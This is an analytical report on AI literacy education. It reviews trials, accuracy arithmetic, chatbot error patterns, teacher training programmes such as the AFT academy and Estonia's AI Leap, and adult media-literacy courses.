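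Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. The exercise did not raise scores, but it led students to produce a wider range of ideas and to explain more clearly when their ideas might fail. Students who had ChatGPT and did the exercise got both benefits. OpenAI points out that students still had to evaluate what ChatGPT gave them, but the trial did not measure how well they did so. Graders rewarded recommendations that addressed the shop's marketing goals, so a student could have scored well by copying good advice without reading it closely. OpenAI also has an interest in evidence that ChatGPT improves students' work, so a repeat by researchers with no stake in the result would be useful.

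| Trial | Teaching | Time of test | Effect on judging AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | Immediately | More right advice rejected, no clear change for wrong advice |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop, 2 hours | 2 days later | Fewer weak prompts accepted, more follow-up questions |
| Xiong | Four sessions, 3 hours in all | Within six weeks of the last session | No results published |
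| OpenAI | One reasoning exercise, not about AI | On one assignment | Not measured |

The first two rows suggest that practising checks works better than explaining how AI works, but they can't prove it, because the French pupils also had nearly thirty times as much teaching, were younger, used a live chatbot and took a different kind of test. A fair comparison would teach two groups for two hours each, explaining how AI works to one group and having the other practise checks. It would also test them more than once. Media literacy lessons lose part of their effect within a year and sometimes leave pupils doubting true claims. None of these AI trials ran long enough to show whether lessons on chatbots do the same.

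Good tests are scarce as well. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are designing a test of how well employees work with AI. Their paper, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which measured what people could do. Even whether someone accepts or rejects an AI's answer is an imperfect measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a person who accepts it may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer independently.

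### When extra doubt pays off

Imagine a course that teaches pupils to question a chatbot's answers to yes-or-no questions. Before it, pupils reject 50% of the wrong answers and accept 90% of the right ones. Afterwards they reject 70% of the wrong answers but accept only 85% of the right ones. With only two possible answers, a pupil who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, and a pupil who rejects a right answer ends up with the wrong one. The share of questions pupils get right is then

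(share of AI answers that are right × share of those accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of those rejected)

Whether the course helped depends on how often the chatbot is right.

| Chatbot is right | Pupils right before | Pupils right after | Change (points) | If they believed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 70.0% | 77.5% | +7.5 | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 82.0% | 82.0% | 0 | 80% |
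| 98% of the time | 89.2% | 84.7% | −4.5 | 98% |

The pupils' skills are the same in every row. A researcher who tested the course with half the answers wrong, as Puppart and Aru did with theirs, would report a clear success. But if the same pupils used a chatbot at home that was right 98% of the time, they would do worse than a classmate who believed everything it said.

The example favours the course, because pupils who reject a wrong answer often don't find the right one. In Estonia, pupils rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four remaining options at random. If the pupils in the example also found the right answer 32% of the time, the gain in the first row would shrink from 7.5 points to about 0.7.

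So far, all errors have counted equally, but accepting a wrong dose of a medicine is far worse than rejecting a right one and asking a pharmacist. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, then in every 100 questions the course prevents 0.4 acceptances of wrong answers (20% of 2) and adds 4.9 rejections of right ones (5% of 98). The course prevents more harm than it adds only if 0.4*k* is greater than 4.9, which means *k* must be more than about 12. It would be lower than that for most homework questions, but could easily be higher for questions about medicines, money or legal trouble.

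Peh and colleagues express the same idea as a rule for how strong a sign of error should be before a person acts on it:

threshold = (chance the statement is true ÷ chance it is wrong) × (stakes if it is true ÷ stakes if it is wrong)

The stakes are what a person would gain by deciding correctly plus what they would lose by deciding wrongly. If the stakes are the same for right and wrong answers and a chatbot is right 98% of the time, the threshold is 98 ÷ 2, or 49. A pupil should then reject an answer only if whatever makes her doubt it is at least 49 times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. Odd phrasing would rarely meet that threshold. If the stakes are ten times higher when the answer is wrong, the threshold drops to about 5. The imaginary course led pupils to reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 5% of right ones, a ratio of four, so with equal stakes its benefits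 and harms balance when right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one.

Pupils who check a doubtful answer instead of rejecting it avoid most of the loss, because they keep the answers that turn out to be right, but checking takes time. Out of 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, the pupils in the example would have doubted 108 before the course and 161 after it. If they looked up every answer they doubted, the extra 53 checks would catch four more errors, or about one for every 13 checks. At two minutes a check, that is nearly half an hour per error, which is far too long for a quiz but well worth it for a prescription.

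Schools should also worry about students relying too little on AI. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quiz problems, found that students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong in 14.6% of attempts. They followed incorrect suggestions less often.

### Errors that are rarer and harder to see

The 98% in the example is plausible. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers, who work at Google, kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had got wrong, so the best models probably make even fewer errors on ordinary questions of this kind.

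The questions also tested consistency. They came in groups of four close variants, and a model passed a group only if it answered each variant correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers. The best five models passed 86% of the groups on average, and the top one, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

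This pattern affects one of the easiest checks a pupil can make, which is to ask again. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and asking twice can expose those errors. The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, where asking again would only make the pupil more confident in a wrong answer. Asking a second chatbot may not help either. On one question about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

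The mistakes are also harder to recognise. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed a detail the researchers had changed. A pupil who knows the riddle is likely to make the same mistake.

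Pupils also can't judge the risk of a wrong answer from how hard a question seems. People in the study did worst on logic and maths, where the models did best, and best on pictures, where the models did worst. The models' tone is no more reliable. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so pupils can infer little even from a hesitant answer.

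The study is limited as evidence about schoolwork because the models could not search the web or run code, and the questions were puzzles of a few lines. A history essay contains many claims, some more obscure than anything in the test, and a model can give the right date for a riot but the wrong cause. If each of 20 claims in an essay were 98% likely to be right, and errors were independent, the essay would be error-free only about two-thirds of the time.

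Pupils may also find it harder to question AI answers that come with sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered medical questions alone and then with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, doctors who had been right on their own kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, and 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also helped doctors who had been wrong, who took up correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, but doctors are much better able than pupils to resist a false claim in their own field.

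Expertise offers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with the help of AI suggestions. When the AI just gave a wrong verdict, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the members of the public 75.5%. Pupils new to a subject lack the experience of either group.

### Lessons that do not depend on a chatbot's blunders

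Lessons built on spotting mistakes are harder to teach when the mistakes become rare. The teacher in Charleston could count on an AI map with "Sopth" printed across Egypt. A teacher who asks a current chatbot in class what caused the 1919 riot will probably get the right answer, and pupils may conclude that they can trust the chatbot. If she instead shows a bad answer saved from an older model, pupils learn about the errors of a chatbot that no longer exists.

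While building their test, Peh and colleagues found that a current commercial model made too few mistakes for candidates to find. In about 700 simulated runs in October 2026, the model spotted planted contradictions and errors. When given a faulty draft and its source, it corrected all the errors in every run, and when told to state a falsehood about some documents, it refused every time. The team now uses software to insert errors into the AI's draft after the model has replied. They also warn that a question that relies on a model's bad habits has to be retested when the model changes, and dropped if the new model does too well on it without a candidate's help.

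Teachers can plant errors too. A good exercise would copy the errors that models still make, such as a single wrong figure in a good answer, a real source that does not support the claim beside it, or the textbook answer to a question that has changed. Teachers need to know the subject and current AI well to write such exercises. The class should also see right answers that look odd, so that pupils can't earn marks just by being suspicious.

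Another approach is to teach with a less capable chatbot, whose errors are still easy to find. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which undergraduates used a deliberately weaker model. Students who had to think about a problem before consulting the model rated its answers less credible (5.65 on average) than students who used it freely (6.60). Students who had to verify its answers gave an average rating of 6.22, which did not differ clearly from either group's. Teachers in any classroom can easily require pupils to think first, as Scott Kern does in Newark. But the trial measured how credible students found the model, and it would be a mistake for them to carry low trust in a weak chatbot over to a strong one.

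In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots on a platform that secretly replaced some replies with fluent but false ones. It did so only when a pupil's instructions to the chatbot were vague or contradictory, and stopped once the instructions improved. The pupils got practice with convincing errors, but some could have learned that careful instructions make a chatbot truthful. Some pupils aged 10 to 13 built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. The youngest pupils may therefore need more basic teaching first. The researchers did not test whether participants' judgement improved compared with that of pupils who had not taken part.

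Looking up a claim in an independent source works whichever model produced it. As errors become rarer, by the arithmetic above, it makes more sense to check only the claims that would do harm if they were wrong. Peh and colleagues suggest another method that works with any model, in which people hand in work done with AI and then answer questions about it with the AI switched off. In school, a pupil might explain what her essay says caused the riot and how she knows. A pupil who had pasted in an answer without reading it would have trouble, even if the answer was right.

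Testing pupils is harder when errors are rare. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a realistic test would need 500 answers to include ten wrong ones. A school can instead use equal numbers of right and wrong answers if it separately reports the share of wrong answers pupils reject and the share of right answers they accept. Anyone can then calculate, as in the table of imaginary pupils, how those pupils would fare with a chatbot of any accuracy. When a new model comes out, the school can repeat the calculation and may find that a course that helped its pupils two years earlier now makes them worse off.

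## What teachers are being taught about AI

Few courses yet teach teachers the skills to plant a convincing error in a chatbot's answer, or to tell from a test whether pupils have become better at judging answers or just more doubtful. The best-known programmes mostly show teachers how to use AI in their own work, such as planning lessons and writing to parents, and their organisers know little about what teachers do differently afterwards.

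### A union's academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York City affiliate and three AI developers. According to Particle.news' *Teachers' Union and Tech Giants Launch $23 Million AI Academy*, Microsoft committed $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (including $2 million in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about one in ten nationwide according to K-12 Dive.

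That comes to $57.50 per teacher. Britain's lottery-funded scheme had about £450 per teacher 25 years ago, and coaching costs at least $3,300 per teacher. The Academy can therefore pay for workshops and online courses, but not for anyone to visit teachers' classrooms afterwards unless districts or new donors add money. Its target specifies how many teachers to train, but not how many hours each will get or what a trained teacher should be able to do.

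Teachers do most of the training, with limited help from the developers. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a session in New York on 18 March 2026 where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. At 50 teachers a session, the Academy would need 8,000 sessions to reach its goal, so most teachers will have to learn online or from colleagues who attended.

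Jing Liang Guan, a science teacher, wanted an agent to look for gaps and confusing wording in his lessons. Yasheema Cook, who teaches pupils with disabilities, was building agents to help her write and monitor each pupil's education plan. Others made agents that write letters to parents in the teacher's own style. These agents help busy teachers, but Sparks reports that some experts warn that teachers who leave such letters to AI may remember less about their pupils.

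In all of these examples the agent does part of the teacher's job, and pupils never decide whether to believe an AI. Seth Reznik, who works on Microsoft's training programme, explained that teachers can make an agent less likely to invent things by narrowing the information it draws on. Teachers and pupils still have to notice the errors that remain. Building a chatbot can also help pupils develop their judgement. Scott Kern, for example, had his class study old newspapers before arguing with a chatbot he had made. His decision about when to introduce the chatbot mattered at least as much as his ability to build it.

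### Federal priorities and company courses

President Trump's executive order of April 2025 did more to create demand for training than to settle its content. Heubeck reports that Trump called for "comprehensive AI training for educators" and told officials to prioritize it in discretionary grants, which the government awards by competition. A district that wins a grant still has to find someone to write and teach the course. AI companies are obvious candidates, and they have far more money than the Academy. Sparks puts Microsoft Elevate, the company's training initiative for schools and non-profits, at $4 billion, more than 170 times the Academy's budget.

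Many districts teach teachers only the basics of AI. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD told Heubeck that schools "can't stop with efficiencies". She wants teachers to work out, for example, how to assess a pupil's thinking during the work as well as the finished product.

*What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning* (Nucci, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 60 educators. They saw little value in one-off workshops or sales demonstrations. They wanted time with colleagues who teach the same subject to try AI on their own lessons, change the instructions when the results were poor, and try again. They also complained that sessions overwhelmed beginners or bored experienced users, as British teachers had 25 years earlier. Nucci works for WestEd, which sells the kind of longer training he recommends, but trials of teacher training support his case against one-off sessions.

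The same interviews suggest why so much training stops where it does. Teachers were keenest on AI when it helped with work they already did, such as adapting materials, contacting families and returning feedback faster. A district could train them in these uses over a whole year, with time to practise, and never cover how pupils should treat a chatbot's answers.

Jodi Feikema, who heads the American College of Education, proposes skills closer to critical use. She told The Educator (*America's AI edge stops at the classroom door, study finds*, 2026) that new teachers should be able to check what AI produces, recognise invented information and decide when using AI makes sense. Klein's *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (2026) reports that most American teacher preparation programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI. But newly qualified teachers are a small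 part of the workforce in any one year. For teachers already in post, Feikema would drop some existing training or paperwork to make room for AI courses.

### Estonia's two leaps

Estonia has attempted something more complete with AI Leap 2025, which is modelled on Tiger Leap, a 1990s programme that put computers and the internet into every school and included training in digital skills. In Education Estonia's *Estonia launches AI Leap 2025 to transform education*, President Alar Karis credits Tiger Leap with having "put Estonia on the digital map". That is hard to verify because every school took part, leaving none for comparison, and much else in Estonia changed in the same decade.

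The successor, AI Leap, began in 2025 with all 154 upper secondary schools, about 4,900 teachers and 20,000 pupils. Apolitical's *AI Leap* gives the first year's budget as €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners. That is about €160 per participant, and it also had to cover software and research.

The programme's first teacher training took two days in August 2025, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025). Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia* lists its topics as an overview of the technology, adapting lessons to individual pupils, and combining AI with the digital materials schools already had. Two days is short, but Estonia also planned continuing support. Schools set up groups in which teachers compare what works in their own subjects, principals are responsible for the results, and nine regional managers organise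 seminars and meetings, as Euronews (2026) describes. The teacher groups are a sensible and affordable choice, since regular discussion groups did about as well as coaching in Fletcher-Wood and Sims' review.

Teachers also got a head start, partly by accident. Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December 2025, so pupils received their learning app in late January, five months after their teachers received ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Teachers were ahead only in official access. In early 2024, 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning, while 47% of teachers surveyed ten months later had never used it at work.

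OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app on ChatGPT. A pupil who asks it for an essay on Greek gods gets questions back, such as what the essay is for. Its developers keep testing it against 19 criteria for good tutoring, including whether it prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes. This design probably makes copying harder, but it gives pupils little practice with chatbots that answer at once and are occasionally wrong, which they can still open on their phones. By March, 7,700 pupils had activated the app. Just under half of them used it each week, or fewer than one in five eligible pupils.

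OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* announced a report on the company's European school partnerships in November 2026. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), 794 of the 828 teachers who answered AI Leap's first-year survey had used AI at work, and those who estimated the time saved put it at 1.8 hours a week on average. The pupils' app scored 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents. Only about one in six teachers in the programme answered the survey, and they may have been the keener ones. Even so, their estimate is less than a third of the six hours a week, from Gallup's American research, that OpenAI cited when explaining why it was funding the AFT's academy.

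In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), Piret Oppi, AI Leap's programme manager, argues that using AI often is different from being ready to teach with it, and she does not count heavy use as success. She writes that a teacher who marks only the final answer may not know whether the pupil checked sources or noticed errors, so teachers should also look at pupils' questions, doubts and corrections. If teachers' groups take this up, it would bring the training much closer to critical use.

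The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to find out how the app affects learning. OpenAI's November report included no results on learning. Because the trial tests the app, its results may provide little evidence about whether the training changed how teachers teach.

### Little guidance, plenty of confidence

*Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American teachers from February and March 2026. It found that 82% had received no formal guidance on using AI in their work, including 48% who had only informal guidance and 34% who had none. Guidance was least common for one-to-one teaching and tutoring, where 69% had received none.

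Part of the reason is that some districts are waiting for guidance from government. Nick McGurk, an assistant principal in Illinois, told Langreo that his district wanted to hear from the state, and perhaps the federal government, before writing a policy it might have to rewrite. Joseph South of ISTE+ASCD said that administrators never studied AI either and feel unable to advise on it. Gallup asked teachers about their own tasks. A school could write clear rules on AI and grading and still leave a history teacher unsure what to do when a pupil brings in a chatbot's false account of a riot.

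Still, 83% of educators surveyed in July 2026 were confident that they were prepared to teach AI literacy, though only 24% saw it as a formal expectation of their job, according to *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026). The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,019 educators for IBM, which sells AI. More of the educators got their information about AI in education from social media (39%) than from professional development (30%).

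Some of this confidence can't have come from training. Education Week had found a few months earlier that 42% of teachers had received none. If the same was true of IBM's sample, at least a quarter of educators felt prepared without any (83 + 42 − 100 = 25). This calculation is rough, because IBM's sample included principals and other staff. AI literacy is also broad enough that a teacher who can explain how to write a prompt may fairly feel prepared to teach it. The educators IBM surveyed were much less sure of their pupils, and only 42% thought pupils were able to think critically before accepting what AI produces.

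### What trained educators did

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, looked at behaviour instead. They followed 87 university educators who took an online Carnegie Mellon University course that covered AI's limits and how to evaluate its answers. The course was designed to take about 36 hours over nine weeks, far more training than most schoolteachers get on AI. For the main assignment, the educators wrote instructions in ordinary English to build 214 chatbots for their own work, such as one that answers students' questions about course rules. The researchers analysed these instructions and more than 17,000 messages exchanged with the chatbots over a year and a half.

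The educators left the template unedited for 27 of the 214 chatbots. The other 187 sets of instructions all covered what the chatbot should do, but only 9.6% mentioned the risk of false answers. The educators repeatedly tested and improved just 14% of all 214 chatbots, and did no real testing on 19%.

| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Educators confident they can teach AI literacy | 83% | Morning Consult |
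| Educators who think pupils are able to think critically before accepting AI outputs | 42% | Morning Consult |
| Chatbot instructions, written during a 36-hour course, that mention false answers | 9.6% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Chatbots from that course tested and improved repeatedly | 14% | Xiao and colleagues |

The 9.6% figure probably overstates the neglect. 57% of the instructions set some limit on accuracy or scope, and an educator may know that chatbots invent things but doubt that an instruction will stop them. The figure for testing is harder to excuse, although among the 36 chatbots that reached students or staff, those with more testing failed about as often as the others.

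The educators mostly tested their chatbots with questions a cooperative student would ask. Their tests covered 91% of the ordinary uses that later came up, but only 26% of the ways people later misused the chatbots, such as pressing for answers to an assignment. Some chatbots gave the answer, and 92% of those failures came from chatbots whose instructions already forbade it. The educators had seldom tested whether those instructions worked. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving each new class the failures from earlier classes to test for.

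Nobody tested the educators before the course, so it may have helped them. They were also university staff, and designing a chatbot is a different task from judging one answer. Still, most of them did not evaluate their own chatbots persistently, even though they had recently finished lessons on evaluating AI's answers.

### Why evaluations ask teachers how they feel

Studies like this are unusual. Xiao and colleagues found that evaluators of AI courses for educators rely almost entirely on confidence and attitude scales, knowledge tests and interviews, usually as the course ends. These are the easiest data to collect. Participants can complete a questionnaire in five minutes before they leave, whereas observing lessons means finding teachers months later, getting permission from their schools and paying observers. There is also no standard test of whether a teacher can teach pupils to judge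 an AI answer, so an evaluator who wanted to measure this would have to write one.

Organisers have little reason to pay for tests of what participants learned. A funder that has promised to train 400,000 people can use an attendance list to show that it kept its promise, and participants usually rate the training well. Chinese teachers studied by Loyalka and colleagues gave 4.5 out of 5 to a course that had no effect. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which self-reported and tested AI literacy differed even within the same group of people.

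Their own method suggests an easy improvement. If the final assignment is something teachers will use in class, such as a set of right and wrong chatbot answers for pupils to judge, organisers can collect it and later check how pupils did with it. New trials won't fill the gap by themselves. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies of generative AI in education in November, up from 20 in March, but studies of AI that pupils use grew fastest. Trials of pupils' apps don't necessarily show what makes a good course for teachers.

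### The argument over company money

The AFT gives two main reasons for taking the companies' money. In an email on launch day, it told members that the Trump administration was hostile to public education, so the union could not count on the federal government. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Sparks that teachers want to be "in the driver's seat" instead of the companies or their districts. On this view, if the companies are going to train teachers anyway, it is better for a union to run the courses.

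The union has since tried to bind its partners to legally enforceable protections for pupils and teachers, announcing a standard with Microsoft in September 2026 (AFT, 2026). Companies that can't meet the requirements of the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (National Academy for AI Instruction, 2026) may not supply the Academy, and any school district can ask for the same protections in its own contracts. *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026) reported that the protections would be open to all districts from 1 November. Anthropic signed an agreement that month, according to the AFT (2026).

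Critics on the left see a conflict of interest. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with a company that pays for its academy. The site is hostile to the union's leaders on most subjects, but it is right that Microsoft pays for the academy. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* (2026), the campaign group Fairplay praised the unions for winning protections, but said that Congress and the states should have acted first and asked whether AI products belong in schools at all.

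The agreements address concerns about pupils' data better than concerns about what teachers learn. A chatbot maker gains when teachers use chatbots more, and gains much less from a good lesson on when not to use one. That lesson can be left out without anyone censoring the course, because trainers who know the product well will naturally teach what it can do, as they did in New York in March.

Company money can't be the whole explanation. Britain's scheme was publicly funded and explicitly aimed to teach when not to use computers, yet it still became largely training in how to operate them. Operating skills are easier to teach and check, whoever pays. The AFT could settle much of the argument by publishing its course materials, which would show how often the right decision in an exercise is not to use AI.

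Estonia shares the problem, since half of the money for its programme is private and its app depends on OpenAI. The AI Leap foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to look for risks and published the list of twelve, which includes a supplier raising prices, a foreign provider's values displacing Estonian ones, and extra work for tired teachers. In its November report, OpenAI recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse, and says that account activations and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. That is good advice for the courses OpenAI funds as well as for its software.

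### What the PISA test in 2029 can show

The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international tests of fifteen-year-olds. Pupils will use simulated versions of the internet, social media and AI tools. This is clearly better than asking teachers whether they feel prepared, because it will test what pupils can do, using a representative sample of each country's fifteen-year-olds. These pupils are about 13 now, so training that teachers receive in the next two years could still benefit them.

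The 2029 PISA results will show which countries' pupils are better at judging what they see and how large the gaps are between richer and poorer pupils, but not what causes these differences. In existing PISA data, pupils who use chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science (roughly 0.2 SD), Andreas Schleicher of the OECD reports in the Korean summary. He cautions that this does not mean chatbots caused the difference, since weaker pupils may use them more. The same caution will apply if pupils with AI lessons do better in 2029, because schools that offer such lessons differ in other ways.

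PISA also changes its extra subject with each round, testing global competence in 2018 and creative thinking in 2022. Unless the OECD repeats the AI test, countries won't be able to use it to tell whether their pupils have improved. Countries can also decline the extra subject, as the United States and England did in 2018.

The test will also provide little evidence about AI Leap, because most Estonian fifteen-year-olds are in the ninth grade and the programme starts in the tenth. A high Estonian score would be good news about Estonian schools, but politicians who credited AI Leap with it would probably be wrong.

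PISA scores will probably overstate pupils' ability, as the tests in the East African trials did, because pupils taking a test know that something needs judging. The simulated AI tools will also be a little old by 2029, because the OECD has to finish the tasks well beforehand. How the OECD marks the tasks matters most. The countries with the most suspicious pupils could score highest unless the tasks include correct AI answers and the OECD publishes separately how often pupils believed them.

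## Reaching adults who have left school

Most people who use AI left school years ago, and even a perfect school programme would take decades to reach most adults. Faster routes include courses for older people, short online tips, free courses open to anyone and training at work. Few researchers have tested whether any of these makes adults better at judging an AI answer.

### How slowly schools change the adult population

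Adults aged 18 to 80 make up about 62 year-groups, and one year-group leaves school each year. If every school began a perfect programme on critical use of AI today, then after ten years ten year-groups, or about 16% of adults, would have finished school under it.

Schools can't teach such a programme until their teachers know how, and schools in Peru were still improving five years after they went online. If training teachers took five years, only five year-groups would have finished school under the programme by the tenth year, and they would make up 8% of adults.

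| Years from now | Programme starts at once | Programme starts five years late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 8% |
| 20 | 32% | 24% |
| 31 | 50% | 42% |
| 62 | 100% | 92% |

The eight-percentage-point gap lasts because people who leave school during the delay don't go back. After 62 years, the 8% who missed the teaching would be in their late seventies.

The real share would probably be lower than 16% in countries where births have fallen, because the youngest year-groups there are smaller. The first pupils to leave would also have had only a few months of lessons. But the share among AI users would be higher if older people used AI less. If nobody over 50 used it, ten year-groups would be 31% of potential users (10 ÷ 32).

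Real programmes also fail to teach every pupil. A year after the Informed Health Choices lessons in East African secondary schools, the pass rate was about 24 percentage points higher among pupils who had taken them. If lessons on AI worked as well and the gain never faded, ten years of teaching in every school would raise the share of all adults who could pass by about four points (16% of 24), or about two points with the five-year delay.

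Schools can reach some adults sooner through their pupils. The course in Bihar, for example, improved parents' judgement of health stories. American schools make little use of this route. In Morning Consult's July 2026 survey, 65% of parents had used AI tools. Only 20% got information about AI in education from their school or district, while 52% got it from social media.

### Courses for older people

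Before the 2020 American election, the non-profit journalism organisation MediaWise offered people over 60 a free one-hour online course on spotting false news. The course moved slowly, used presenters the audience would recognise from television, and concentrated on Facebook. It taught lateral reading, among other skills. Moore and Hancock (2022) compared 143 people who took the course with 238 who did not in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*. Everyone judged six headlines at the start and six different ones later, half of them true.

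| Headlines judged correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Course, all headlines | 64% | 85% |
| Course, true headlines only | 52% | 88% |
| Course, false headlines only | 75% | 82% |
| No course, all headlines | 55% | 57% |

Most of the gain came from people believing true headlines, whereas some lessons make people more doubtful in general. This matters because about 99% of the news people see is not false, by one estimate that Moore and Hancock cite.

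The likely reason is that people looked up the headlines. According to *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review of digital programmes, the chance that someone on the course researched a headline before judging it rose from 4% to 71%. All twelve headlines came from stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had already checked, so a search had a good chance of finding the answer. But someone checking what a chatbot said about her own combination of medicines will rarely find a page that shows whether it is right.

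*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to check misinformation sometimes came to believe it more. Adults who are told to look things up therefore also need to be taught which results to trust, something Wineburg's fact-checkers were very good at judging.

Moore and Hancock's comparison is also weaker than a randomised trial. MediaWise recruited the people who took the course, while a survey company supplied the comparison group. The course takers were better at the task before they started. They had also volunteered for a course on false news and knew what it had taught them to do. The study does not show whether they still looked headlines up a year later.

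Other courses for older people concentrate on using devices. *Impact of a culturally adapted digital literacy intervention on older people* describes five face-to-face sessions followed by three months of remote support from trained university students. The 32 participants became better at using digital technology than the 24 people who did not take the course, but it had no direct effect on their health literacy, the ability to understand health information. Teachers in Britain's lottery-funded scheme similarly learned to use computers without learning to judge when to use them.

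Older adults seem to want lessons about AI. Participants in *AI Literacy Education for Older Adults* (2025) generally thought AI literacy was important and were strongly motivated to learn. But voluntary courses may miss those who need them most. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* found that whether younger pensioners checked information was more closely associated with their education than with their income, and people who did well at school are probably the most likely to sign up for another course.

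### Short tips online

Tips on spotting false news can reach adults without requiring them to enrol, because a social media company can show them to everyone who opens its app. Facebook did this in 14 countries. Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested a close copy of Facebook's list around elections in the United States and India (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*). They measured discernment as the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines. The tips widened this gap by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. For the Americans, a one-point gap would become about 1.27 points.

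People who saw the tips trusted both true and false headlines less, but their trust in the false ones fell further. The tips did worse with medical news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that they made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. That added doubt may seriously harm a patient if it leads them to reject sound advice about a screening test.

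The evidence on how long tips work is mixed. According to the cancer study, gains from tips about political news seem to last several weeks, but two more recent experiments found that little of the gain remained after a short time. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults to lessons on checking a news outlet, lessons on checking a single claim, or a comparison group. The lessons brought small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, discernment had improved in every group, including the comparison group, so the lessons can't account for all of the improvement.

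Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026), in *Rhyme or reason*, suspected that people forget tips because there are too many of them. Facebook's list asks readers to do ten things, several of which take more time than most people will spend while scrolling. The researchers replaced the list with a Dutch rhyme that means "Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!" People who learned the rhyme judged information better than those who saw ordinary tips or nothing, but only immediately after learning it.

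The rhyme would be poor advice for chatbots even if people remembered it, because it relies on false claims feeling odd, and most errors from current chatbots don't. Chatbot users would do better to remember one short rule about checking, such as looking up anything that would harm their health or lose them money if it were wrong.

Repeating a lesson may help it last. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that follow-ups designed to refresh people's memory of a lesson prolonged its effect. An online platform can send reminders cheaply, whereas a school loses touch with its pupils when they leave.

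### A free course for everyone

Elements of AI is the best-known attempt to teach a whole population about AI. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor launched the free online course, which takes 30 to 60 hours, in 2018. More than two million people in over 170 countries have registered, as Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI*. About 40% are women. A quarter are over 45, so the course reaches people long out of school.

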